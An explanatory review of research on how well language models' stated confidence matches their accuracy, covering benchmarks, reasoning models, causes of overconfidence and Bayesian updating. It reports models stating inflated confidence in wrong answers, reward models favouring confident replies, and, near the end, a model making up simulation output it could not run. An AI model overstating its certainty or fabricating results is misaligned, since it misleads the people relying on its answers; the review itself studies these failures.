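The eleven-model study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), used six sets of questions and preregistered analyses. The table averages its published figures over the eleven models, with gaps calculated before rounding.

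| Question set | Task | Right | Stated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Rate a supplied answer, about half of them false | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| LifeEval | Predict a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law-school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% | −12 |
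| SciQ | Multiple-choice science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 |

The models got 59% of the logic puzzles and 94% of the reading questions right, but stated almost the same confidence on both. This is the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence grows with difficulty and turns into underconfidence when questions are easy enough. Psychologists have known about the same pattern in people since the 1970s.

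How hard a question is depends on the model. Four of the eleven models got at least 95% of the logic puzzles right and were, on average, slightly underconfident. The other seven averaged 37% correct, with an average stated confidence of 78%. The overall gap of 25 points between confidence and accuracy describes neither group. It is also based on only 86 puzzles, because the researchers kept only those for which every model gave a usable reply.

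The question sets also differ in answer format, not only in difficulty. The models had to give a probability for every option on the logic, reading and science questions, but only a single number on BoolQ. Tian and colleagues found that writing out several guesses reduces overconfidence, so the format may explain part of the underconfidence on SAT-EN and SciQ.

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary only the difficulty of its questions. A typical question describes an American by sex and an age already reached, such as a man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US Social Security life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers can compare the stated probability with the actual one instead of relying on whether a guess turns out right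 or wrong.

When the guess had to fall within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. When it had to fall within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. The stated probability therefore rose by 46 points, while the actual probability rose by 82.

A year before Michael and colleagues called the hard-easy effect in AI a novel finding, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B science questions at school, college and expert level. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.9% on school biology, where it got 95% right, and 48.5% on expert chemistry, where it got 35% right. The models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did in published results.

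Xu and colleagues also asked models how many of ten questions they could answer, without having them answer any. This helped most on hard questions. Llama 3's ECE fell from 50.7% to 22.2% on expert chemistry but rose from 1.4% to 17.1% on college biology. A general drop in confidence would produce this pattern, because it would help only where the model had been overconfident.

### Could it be a statistical artefact?

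A model that states 80% confidence on every question is overconfident by 50 points on a test where it gets 30% right, and underconfident by 15 points on one where it gets 95% right. Any confidence that changes too little with accuracy will produce this pattern, even if the model has no special tendency to overrate itself on hard questions. Michael and colleagues favour this explanation, which psychologists call regression to the mean. They treat confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy, so it stays closer to its average than accuracy does.

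Chance can produce the same pattern even in a perfectly calibrated model if researchers judge difficulty from the answers they are scoring. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on every question and has a 70% chance of getting each one right. Over many ten-question tests, it will by luck get only five right on some and nine right on others. A researcher who classes the first group as hard and the second as easy will find 20 points of overconfidence on the hard tests and 20 points of underconfidence on the easy ones. This artefact can affect any study that sorts small sets of questions by observed accuracy.

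Luck can't explain why overconfidence rises with difficulty in LifeEval, because the researchers set the difficulty in advance and scored answers from life tables. The remaining explanation is that the models' confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. Michael and colleagues measure this with the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which is 0 if confidence follows difficulty fully and 1 if it doesn't respond at all. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, which stated about the same confidence however much room for error the question allowed. It was 0.60 for GPT-4o and only 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1.

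Regression to the mean may explain this pattern, but the stated probabilities still mislead anyone who relies on them. The pattern also affects how to interpret experiments on argument. If a round of objections lowered every probability in LifeEval by 15 points, the gap on the hardest questions would shrink from 25 points to 10, and the gap on the easiest would grow from −12 to −27. Argument would therefore appear to improve calibration in an experiment that used only hard questions and to worsen it in one that used only easy questions.

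### Accuracy and calibration in frontier models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-option questions, three times each. They wrote the questions themselves and kept them private, so that models could not have seen them in training. The questions fall into four equal groups:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
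- calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- recall of a particular word from a well-known book
- facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

The benchmark compares each Brier score with that of someone who guesses at random and honestly states 25%. A guess is right a quarter of the time, so the expected score is

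$$0.25 \times (0.25-1)^2 + 0.75 \times (0.25-0)^2 = 0.1875 .$$

Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than the random guesser, although all five got more than half the questions right. This baseline is hard to beat for a model of middling accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69.4% right. If it had stated 69.4% on every question, its overconfidence gap would have been zero, but its Brier score would have been about 0.212, still worse than the random guesser's. The skill score is a fairer comparison because it compares each model's Brier score with the one it would have got by stating its own average accuracy on every question. The table gives skill scores for seven of the models, calculated from the published averages.

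| Model | Right | Brier | Brier if it always stated its accuracy | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
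| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models that scored worse than the random guesser, but its probabilities still carried some information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's probabilities were much worse than giving the same probability every time. Nearly all of them were either close to 25% or above 80%, and the high ones were often wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is one of the newer models in the study, so calibration does not necessarily improve with each release.

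ffrench-Constant and colleagues report as their main finding that Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated model, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate. This is probably right, but the Brier score is the wrong evidence for it. Both models scored 0.103, and scores varied by 0.006 to 0.012 between runs, so the Brier score can't distinguish the two models. But Claude reached the same score with fewer right answers, so its probabilities must have been better. Its ECE was also lower (0.069 against 0.086), and the difference was wider on a version of ECE that doesn't depend on bins (0.059 against 0.115).

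Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four groups of questions, whereas earlier models were overconfident. However, the benchmark makes it unusually easy for a model to tell when it should be unsure. A model that recognises unknowable questions can state 25% for each and score well on a quarter of the test. Noticing one wrong answer among many similar questions is harder. A good result on one set of questions may also not carry over to another, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was often wrong when it stated 100% in Dai and Wang's tests.

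The study also includes a human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer got 70.5% right, with a Brier score of 0.105 and an ECE of 0.053, which was lower than any model's. One person is too few to say how people in general compare with these models.

### Do reasoning models do better?

Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six of them with ordinary models built on the same base, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

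Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and its ordinary counterpart got 64%, but GLM-Z1 still had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64). The count of 33 is less certain, because the main results tables list identical figures on every test for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, which looks like a copying error.

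In LifeEval, the reasoning models were also better calibrated. The five of them had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the six other models, and an average slope of 0.17, against 0.73. Some of them may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning, and it found strong signs of specific table values in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found almost none in the two Claude reasoning models, yet their slopes were only 0.18 and 0.33. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3 also showed no strong signs of memorisation, and their slopes were 0.60 and 0.996. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain the whole difference. Some of the difference may also arise because the reasoning models are newer and larger than the others.

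On the other question sets in the same study, reasoning models had some of the worst results. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answers supplied in HaluEval a 96% probability of being true on average, but only 52% were true. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on science questions, stating 83% confidence when it got 98% right.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and reached a more negative conclusion. The models often stated confidence above 85% when they were wrong. They looked well calibrated on older tests that they found easy, but poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that they found hard. Across the tests, ECE rose as accuracy fell, so the hard-easy effect appears here too. This relationship was weakest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

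This result conflicts with that of Yoon and colleagues less than the two titles suggest. Mei and colleagues measured how far reasoning models are from perfect calibration but did not test ordinary models, and a reasoning model can be better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart and still be badly overconfident. They also varied how long two of the models reasoned. More reasoning lowered ECE on the expert science questions, where it also raised accuracy by about 11%, but raised ECE on SimpleQA, where accuracy barely changed.

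In *Confidence Bench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved modestly from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort (0.121). These studies suggest that reasoning models usually state better probabilities than similar models not trained to reason, but remain overconfident on factual questions they can't answer by reasoning.

### Guessing is a different measure

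Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all the questions it did not answer correctly. The rate measures willingness to answer, not calibration, because it involves no stated probabilities.

A model can do well on hallucination rate and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers the other 40 wrongly but gives each of those answers only a 5% chance of being right. Its hallucination rate is 100%, even though it correctly rated those answers as very likely wrong. The second declines 38 of the other 40 and answers two wrongly, with 99% confidence in each. Its hallucination rate is only 5% (2 of 40), but anyone who relied on its confidence in those two answers would be badly misled.

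The two measures can also differ within one model. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) presented a model with situations in which it should have been uncertain and recorded how often it expressed certainty. The model did so in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when the test was whether it would abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number on a scale where 5 meant certain. A model that readily declines to answer may therefore still state far too high a probability when asked for one.

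## Why models state too much confidence

Models overrate their answers for several reasons. Training can reward high confidence whether or not it is accurate, and the confidence a model states seems to reflect little of the information the model holds about its own errors. Some models state nearly the same confidence whatever answer they give, or endorse almost any claim about a subject they know little about. These explanations overlap, because any mechanism researchers find inside a model must have come from training.

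### Training that rewards high numbers

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Vandeventer and colleagues argue that this text rarely shows whether confidence was justified, since someone who writes "I'm 90% sure" seldom reports later how many such claims turned out to be true. This argument explains why a model might be badly calibrated, but not why its errors are mostly toward overconfidence. It is also hard to test properly, because that would require training a large model again on different text.

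Most models then go through preference training on human feedback. A "reward model" learns to predict which of two replies people prefer, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report as early evidence that this training makes models overconfident, possibly by concentrating token probabilities on fewer answers. They tested whether it also affects the confidence models state. On commonsense questions, two models spread their confidence scores over much of a 0–10 scale before preference training, but mostly gave scores near the top afterwards.

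To find out why models state too much confidence, Leng and colleagues took replies from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each. When they gave a reward model two copies of the same reply, one with a confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3, it consistently gave a higher reward to the more confident copy, even if people had rejected the reply. The data used to train reward models rarely includes stated confidence, so they have little chance to learn that high confidence in a bad answer is a fault.

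The researchers then trained the reward model further, so that it rewarded high confidence scores on good replies and low ones on bad replies. Language models trained with this corrected reward model had lower ECE and higher AUROC. On school maths problems, for example, Llama3-8B's ECE fell by 6.4 points and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. This is good evidence that preference training contributes to overconfidence in small models. But the corrected reward model also taught the language model which answers deserve high confidence, so some of the improvement could have occurred even if the original bias had contributed little to overconfidence.

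Later work also finds more overconfidence after training, though the size of the change varies. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 88%, while the untuned version stated between 19% and 52%, depending on the experiment and the questions. Mistral-7B stated 63% after tuning and between 34% and 65% before it. The untuned models were already poorly calibrated on maths problems, with an ECE of 15% to 36%, so later training can't be the only cause.

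### Information that the stated number leaves out

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can fit a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts some quantity from these activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about that quantity in a form that a simple model can use.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* fitted one probe to predict how often a model gets a question right over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate. That probe used activations from before the model began to answer, so it measured how hard the question was for the model, not whether a particular answer was wrong.

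Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer, so moving the activations towards higher stated confidence would barely change the accuracy probe's prediction. Two random directions in so large a space would also have a cosine near zero, so the result means only that the two signals were about as unrelated as random directions.

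The two probes used different prompts, which alone could have made them differ. However, the researchers also compared the signals on a shared set of activations. After they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the remaining activations still explained 96% to 99% as much of the variance in stated confidence as before.

They then tested whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes. They used 11 instructions, from very cautious to very confident, to get the model to state high and low confidence on the same questions, and took the average difference in activations. Adding this difference while the model wrote its rating, which is called steering, raised Llama's average stated confidence on maths problems from 45% to 86%. Subtracting it lowered the average to 18%.

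Steering a model by the same amount on every question would mostly shift all the probabilities together, so the researchers used the accuracy probe to choose a separate amount for each question. ECE fell from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral, from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. This suggests that the models' activations contain useful information about difficulty that their stated confidence mostly leaves out. But the probe had learned from records of which questions each model got right, so the steered models had help that an ordinary model doesn't have.

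The study also reports a "reasoning contamination effect". When a model only had to rate its confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, they were opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. The name is misleading, because the model was told to give its rating before its solution, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. The effect must therefore come from the instruction to do both tasks.

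### Parts of the model that push the number up

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the components of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B that produce high confidence scores. Each model answered a factual question and then stated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers took confident wrong answers, replaced each with the correct answer in the transcript, and measured how strongly the model then favoured high numbers over low ones. In many cases this preference fell sharply, and they used these cases to identify the components responsible.

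The preference for high numbers was concentrated in a small part of each model. Qwen has more than 500,000 connections between components, and cutting 3,000 of them removed about three quarters of that preference. The most important components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and at least eight of the top ten were the same on different sets of questions.

Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the top ten components while the model stated its confidence. They took the average difference between the components' activity with the original wrong answer and with the substituted one, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and subtracted the result from the components' activity. With a strength of 0.6, Llama's ECE on a set of often obscure facts fell from 0.570 to 0.020.

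That result is probably less good than it looks. Llama's Brier score at this strength was 0.161, and a model that got 20% of its answers right and stated 20% on all of them would score 0.160. A weaker adjustment left a higher ECE (0.063) but gave a better Brier score (0.146). The stronger one therefore seems to have made the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although Zhao and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would measure this directly. Platt scaling, which only rescales the stated numbers, gave a lower ECE in all four of their comparisons. The experiment is more useful as evidence of where the high numbers come from than as a way to correct them.

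The wording of a model's answer may depend on a different mechanism from the probability it states. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* tested Qwen3-4B on short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in one of three boxes and the story rules out one or two of them. If two boxes remain, the model should write that the pencil "might" be in the blue one, not that it "is". The researchers identified 20 patterns of activity, or features, that promote uncertain wording. Amplifying these features corrected 32 of 34 sentences that were wrongly certain. Suppressing them on stories the model had handled correctly reduced uncertain wording from 99% of replies to none.

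Suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features had no effect, so confident wording appears to be the default when nothing triggers the uncertainty features. But when the model had to give a score from 1 to 5, amplifying the uncertainty features corrected only 1 of 241 errors, because the model already gave the top score an average probability of 0.95. A model could hedge properly in words and still state near-certainty as a number. This study tested one small model, which answered without writing out its reasoning.

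### Does the number depend on the answer?

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) argue in *ADVICE* that a main cause of overconfidence is that a model's stated confidence mostly doesn't depend on which answer it gave. They sampled up to 30 answers to the same trivia question and compared the token probabilities that a model gave to each confidence score from 0 to 9. For many pairs of answers, the probabilities were almost identical. When they replaced the answer with meaningless padding, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B still mostly stated high confidence. Telling a model to consider its answer hardly helped, lowering Gemma 2 9B's ECE on trivia from 21.9% to 21.4%.

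Seo and colleagues then trained models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, so that the models would have high confidence in the right answer and low confidence in the wrong one. Gemma's ECE fell to 6.2% and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.77. The trained models also became less confident when the answer was missing.

This doesn't show that ignoring the answer caused the original overconfidence. ConfTuner, another training method, rewards accurate confidence without specifically targeting dependence on the answer, and it did slightly better on the same questions (5.7% and 0.83). A model that gives nearly everything the top score for some other reason will also show similar confidence across answers.

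Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that stated confidence depends heavily on the answer in a larger model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. They tested whether the model works out its confidence when asked for it or earlier, as it finishes the answer. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break after an answer can't depend on a later request for confidence. Yet steering those activations changed the stated confidence. Copying them from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same.

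The researchers also blocked the flow of information between positions in the text. When they stopped the position that produces the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control. When they stopped it from drawing on the line break, up to 21% changed with a short prompt. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information also travelled through the words in between. The evidence as a whole suggests that the model forms much of its confidence by the end of the answer and retrieves it later.

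The stored confidence is more than a copy of the answer's token probability. Several measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The 10% figure might change with another prompt, because an answer's token probability depends on the text before it (Kim and Kang, 2026, *Same Answer, Different Confidence*).

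When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of the answer with an average over other questions, its confidence fell to the lowest category, whereas the models that Seo and colleagues tested stayed confident without an answer. The two teams removed the answer in different ways, and Kumaran and colleagues tested only answers that had started with high confidence. The models also differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the three smaller models before training. It is not surprising that changing the answer has little effect on a model's confidence when that confidence is only weakly related to whether the answer is right.

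A model can also be more confident in its own answer than in alternatives, even when its answer is wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested this on questions such as Henry Feilden's occupation, which Qwen gave as "architect" instead of "politician". Their measure of confidence fell by 8.5 when they replaced the model's answers with correct ones, by 7.7 with plausible wrong ones such as "priest", and by 8.7 with irrelevant phrases such as "board game". The model seems to have been confident in its answers because they were its own. However, the method favours cases in which a substitution lowers confidence, so the result may not hold for all of the model's answers.

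### Suggestibility

Suppose a model knows almost nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. Asked whether he was born in 1980, it gives a probability of 60%. Asked in a separate conversation whether he was born in 1990, it again gives 60%. The two claims can't both be true, yet their probabilities add up to 120%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use this example to explain suggestibility, a tendency to consider a claim more likely just because it appears in the prompt. They propose that models are most suggestible about subjects they know little about.

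One test used 1,000 trivia questions and Qwen3-8B. For each question, the model produced ten candidate answers and judged each one separately. Its confidence in an answer was measured by P(True), the probability it assigned to the answer being true, rather than by a stated percentage. After a correction for answers that meant the same thing, the probabilities for each question should add up to no more than 1. Both the mean and the median total were higher on questions the model got wrong, although the total was close to zero for many of them. If the model recognised when it didn't know the answer, the total would have been lower on those questions.

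This shows that the model's probabilities were inconsistent, especially where it made mistakes. It is weaker evidence that mentioning a claim caused the inconsistency, because there was no comparison with the model's confidence in an unmentioned claim. The candidates were also answers the model was likely to produce, so it may have found several plausible before seeing them in a prompt.

Their method, DINCO, corrects for the inconsistency by dividing the confidence in an answer by the total over that answer and its rivals:

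$$\text{normalised confidence} = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_c w_c\, f(c)\bigr)} .$$

Here $f(c_0)$ is the confidence in the model's answer, $f(c)$ is the confidence in a rival, and $w_c$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the model answers 1980 with 60% confidence, and gives 60% to 1990 and 30% to 1985. The total is 1.5, so the confidence in 1980 falls to 0.6 / 1.5 = 40%. If the model had given the two rivals 10% each, the total would be 0.8. The formula would then divide by 1 and leave the 60% unchanged, because the true year may not be among the candidates.

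The weights prevent double counting. If the list contained both "in 1990" and "in the year 1990", each at 60%, the unweighted total would be 2.1 and the confidence in 1980 would fall to 29%. A separate language model detects that the two claims are equivalent and gives each a weight of one half, which restores the total to 1.5. Normalising without the weights made ECE worse than not normalising at all (0.358 against 0.240).

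The full method averages the normalised confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree. If the normalised confidence in 1980 were 40% and three of five samples gave that answer, the final figure would be (40% + 60%) / 2 = 50%. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on trivia questions.

| Measure of confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.817 |
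| P(True), normalised | 0.171 | 0.190 | 0.853 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.236 | 0.244 | 0.785 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.155 | 0.879 |

Normalisation improved both ECE and AUROC. A uniform shift in confidence could not have improved AUROC, because it would keep the answers in the same order. Normalisation can change the order, since two answers that both start at 60% can end up at 40% and 60%, depending on how much confidence the model gives to the alternative answers.

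DINCO did less well when Wang and Stengel-Eskin used percentages that the model wrote out. On a harder set of factual questions, it gave GPT-4.1 an ECE of 0.161, compared with 0.220 for agreement among samples. But its AUROC was lower, at 0.605 compared with 0.750, and the Brier scores were almost equal. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a lower ECE and a lower AUROC with DINCO than with agreement, though its Brier score was slightly better. So for stated probabilities, DINCO mainly corrected the overall level of confidence.

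### What these causes predict for a round of argument

None of these experiments included a round of argument, so the predictions here are inferences. Suppose a model says with 90% confidence that Venice is further north than Toronto, and someone objects.

If preference training taught the model that high numbers earn better scores, it should state a high number again after the objection, whether it keeps Venice or switches to Toronto. The round of argument might change its answers, but its confidence would stay too high and would be no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

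If stated confidence is largely separate from the model's internal information about accuracy, an objection could act like steering and lower the stated probability equally for right and wrong answers. Researchers could check this by running an accuracy probe before and after the objection. If the probe's output stayed the same while the stated probability fell, the objection would have changed only what the model reported.

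The evidence for stored confidence suggests that the second probability a model gives may depend on how it is asked. A model that only has to restate its probability may retrieve the number it formed with its first answer, whereas one that has to write out its answer again could form a new number. Comparing the two prompts after the same objection would test this.

If confidence doesn't depend on the answer, the model could switch to Toronto and again state 90%. The substitution results of Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that it would state less than 90% for Toronto, because models are less confident in an answer somebody else supplied, even when that answer is correct.

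If models are suggestible, "It's Toronto" should have more effect than "Are you sure?", because it puts a rival claim in the prompt. The effect should be largest on subjects the model knows little about, where it is also more likely to be wrong. Objecting to every answer could therefore lower its confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones, and so improve discrimination. Agreeing with every answer would worsen discrimination, by raising confidence most where the model is likely to be wrong. But suggestibility alone does not explain why objections counted more than agreement in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*.

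## What a correct update looks like and how models respond to new evidence

Bayes' rule gives the right size for a single change in probability, provided we know how reliable the evidence is.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to Venice being further north than Toronto. It then receives an answer from a source that is right on 80% of such questions and whose errors are independent of the model's.

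The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 70% means odds of 7/3. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence $E$ is if the claim $H$ is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)} .$$

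If Venice is the right answer, the source disagrees with the model 20% of the time. If Toronto is right, it disagrees 80% of the time. Disagreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, and agreement has a ratio of 4:

$$\text{disagrees: } \tfrac{7}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{4}=\tfrac{7}{12}, \text{ or } \tfrac{7}{19}\approx 37\% \qquad\quad \text{agrees: } \tfrac{7}{3}\times 4=\tfrac{28}{3}, \text{ or } \tfrac{28}{31}\approx 90\% .$$

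After a disagreement, a model that started at 70% for Venice should switch to Toronto, with a probability of 63%. A model that started at 95% should keep Venice and drop only to 83%. The same strength of evidence lowers the probability of Venice by 33 points in the first case and 12 in the second. Researchers often measure updates in the logarithm of the odds because the same evidence always shifts it by the same amount.

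With more than two possible answers, the strength of a report as evidence also depends on which mistakes its source tends to make. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the example of a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. If faulty calculators usually show 137 for this sum, the report is weak evidence for 137. If they show random numbers, it is much stronger evidence, because a faulty calculator would rarely show 137.

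### The martingale property

Before the source replies, the model can work out how likely each reply is. It should expect agreement with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and disagreement with probability 0.38. Its average probability for Venice after the reply is then

$$0.62\times\tfrac{28}{31} + 0.38\times\tfrac{7}{19} = 0.56 + 0.14 = 0.70 ,$$

which is where it started. This is the martingale property: a rational reasoner's expected future probability equals its present one. It holds for any evidence, because multiplying each possible $P(H\mid E)$ by the probability of $E$ and adding up the results always gives $P(H)$.

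The property allows large changes in probability but not predictable ones. If a model's probability is 90% and will predictably fall to 60% after the next objection, whatever that objection is, it should already be 60%. The Martingale Score of He et al. is based on this idea.

A model can satisfy this property and still respond more strongly to disagreement than to agreement. In the example, the model rises by 20 points after agreement and falls by 33 after disagreement, and the two balance out because agreement is more likely. A stronger response to disagreement is therefore not enough to show bias. If an experimenter sends only disagreements and the model takes them to be independent opinions, even a perfectly rational model will lower its probability on average.

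*Are Large Language Models Bayesian?* treats the martingale property as a basic requirement for Bayesian learning and reports that language models violate it. *From Drift to Coherence* found violations when a model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its probabilities drifted early in the sequence, although it received no new information.

### Order and overlap

Because likelihood ratios multiply, the order of the evidence does not affect the final probability, a property called order invariance. Suppose another independent source, right 60% of the time, supports Venice, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the model receives this evidence after the disagreement, its probability goes from 70% to 37% and then up to 47%. If it receives this evidence first, its probability goes from 70% to 78% and then down to 47%. Order invariance assumes that the order itself carries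 no information, which may be false when a lawyer has chosen what the court hears first.

The simple multiplication also assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how far three agreeing reports from one source should move a model that starts at 50%, when each report is right 65% of the time. If the reports' errors are independent, they count as three reports and justify 87%. If the reports are copies, they count as one and justify 65%. If the correlation between them is 0.3, they count as about 1.7 and justify 74%. A debater who makes the same point three times has therefore supplied less evidence than three people who reached it separately.

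### Coherent updates from a bad starting point

Bayes' rule determines how a probability should change, but not whether the starting probability was right. Suppose a model states 90% on 100 two-option questions and gets only 60 right. It then sees the 80% source's answer to each question. On average, the source agrees with 56 of the model's answers, of which 48 are right, and disagrees with 44, of which 12 are right. The table shows results for the model's first answers.

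| | After agreement | After disagreement | Average | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actually right | 86% | 27% | 60% | |
| Stated, updating from 90% | 97% | 69% | 85% | 0.241 |
| Stated, updating from 60% | 86% | 27% | 60% | 0.156 |

The model starts at 90% and follows Bayes' rule on every question, but it still ends up overconfident in both groups. Its Brier score improves from 0.330 to 0.241 because the source provides real information. If the model had first lowered every 90% to 60%, the same updates would have left it perfectly calibrated.

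That first step, from 90% to 60%, breaks the martingale rule because it is a uniform shift that anyone who knew the model's record could have predicted. It is still a clear improvement, lowering the Brier score from 0.330 to 0.240 before the source has replied. An overconfident reasoner that keeps the same answers can become calibrated only by lowering its probabilities predictably, so breaking the rule is not proof of worse reasoning. A model can also obey the rule without reasoning well, for example by stating 90% whatever it hears.

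The example also shows that a researcher who tests the rule only on averages could mistake a bad starting probability for faulty updating. When the model updates from 90%, its average falls predictably to 85%, even though every update is correct. The average falls because the source agreed on only 56% of the questions, while a starting probability of 90% implies agreement on 74%.

### When the prompt supplies the probabilities

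Recent models can do the arithmetic of Bayes' rule almost perfectly when they are given every number they need. Shao and colleagues gave four models six reports from two sources and told the models how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. They also tested an instruction to count each source only once, a common remedy for double counting.

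This instruction was bad advice when the reports were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 cases, and their mean squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Following the rule exactly produces the same error, so both models must have been almost exactly right before they received the instruction. Claude Haiku 5.5's initial answers were less accurate, and the instruction made them worse when the reports were independent and better when the reports were copies.

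Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that a model's ability to update correctly depends on letting it reason first. They invented worlds with eight fictional classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave the model all the probabilities needed to interpret the results. By the end, models that had to answer without reasoning gave the true class a probability that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian reasoner's. When allowed to reason, recent models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner throughout.

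In a harder version, no formula gives the exact answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as the method needed, but it couldn't run one and either made up the output or used a crude approximation. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

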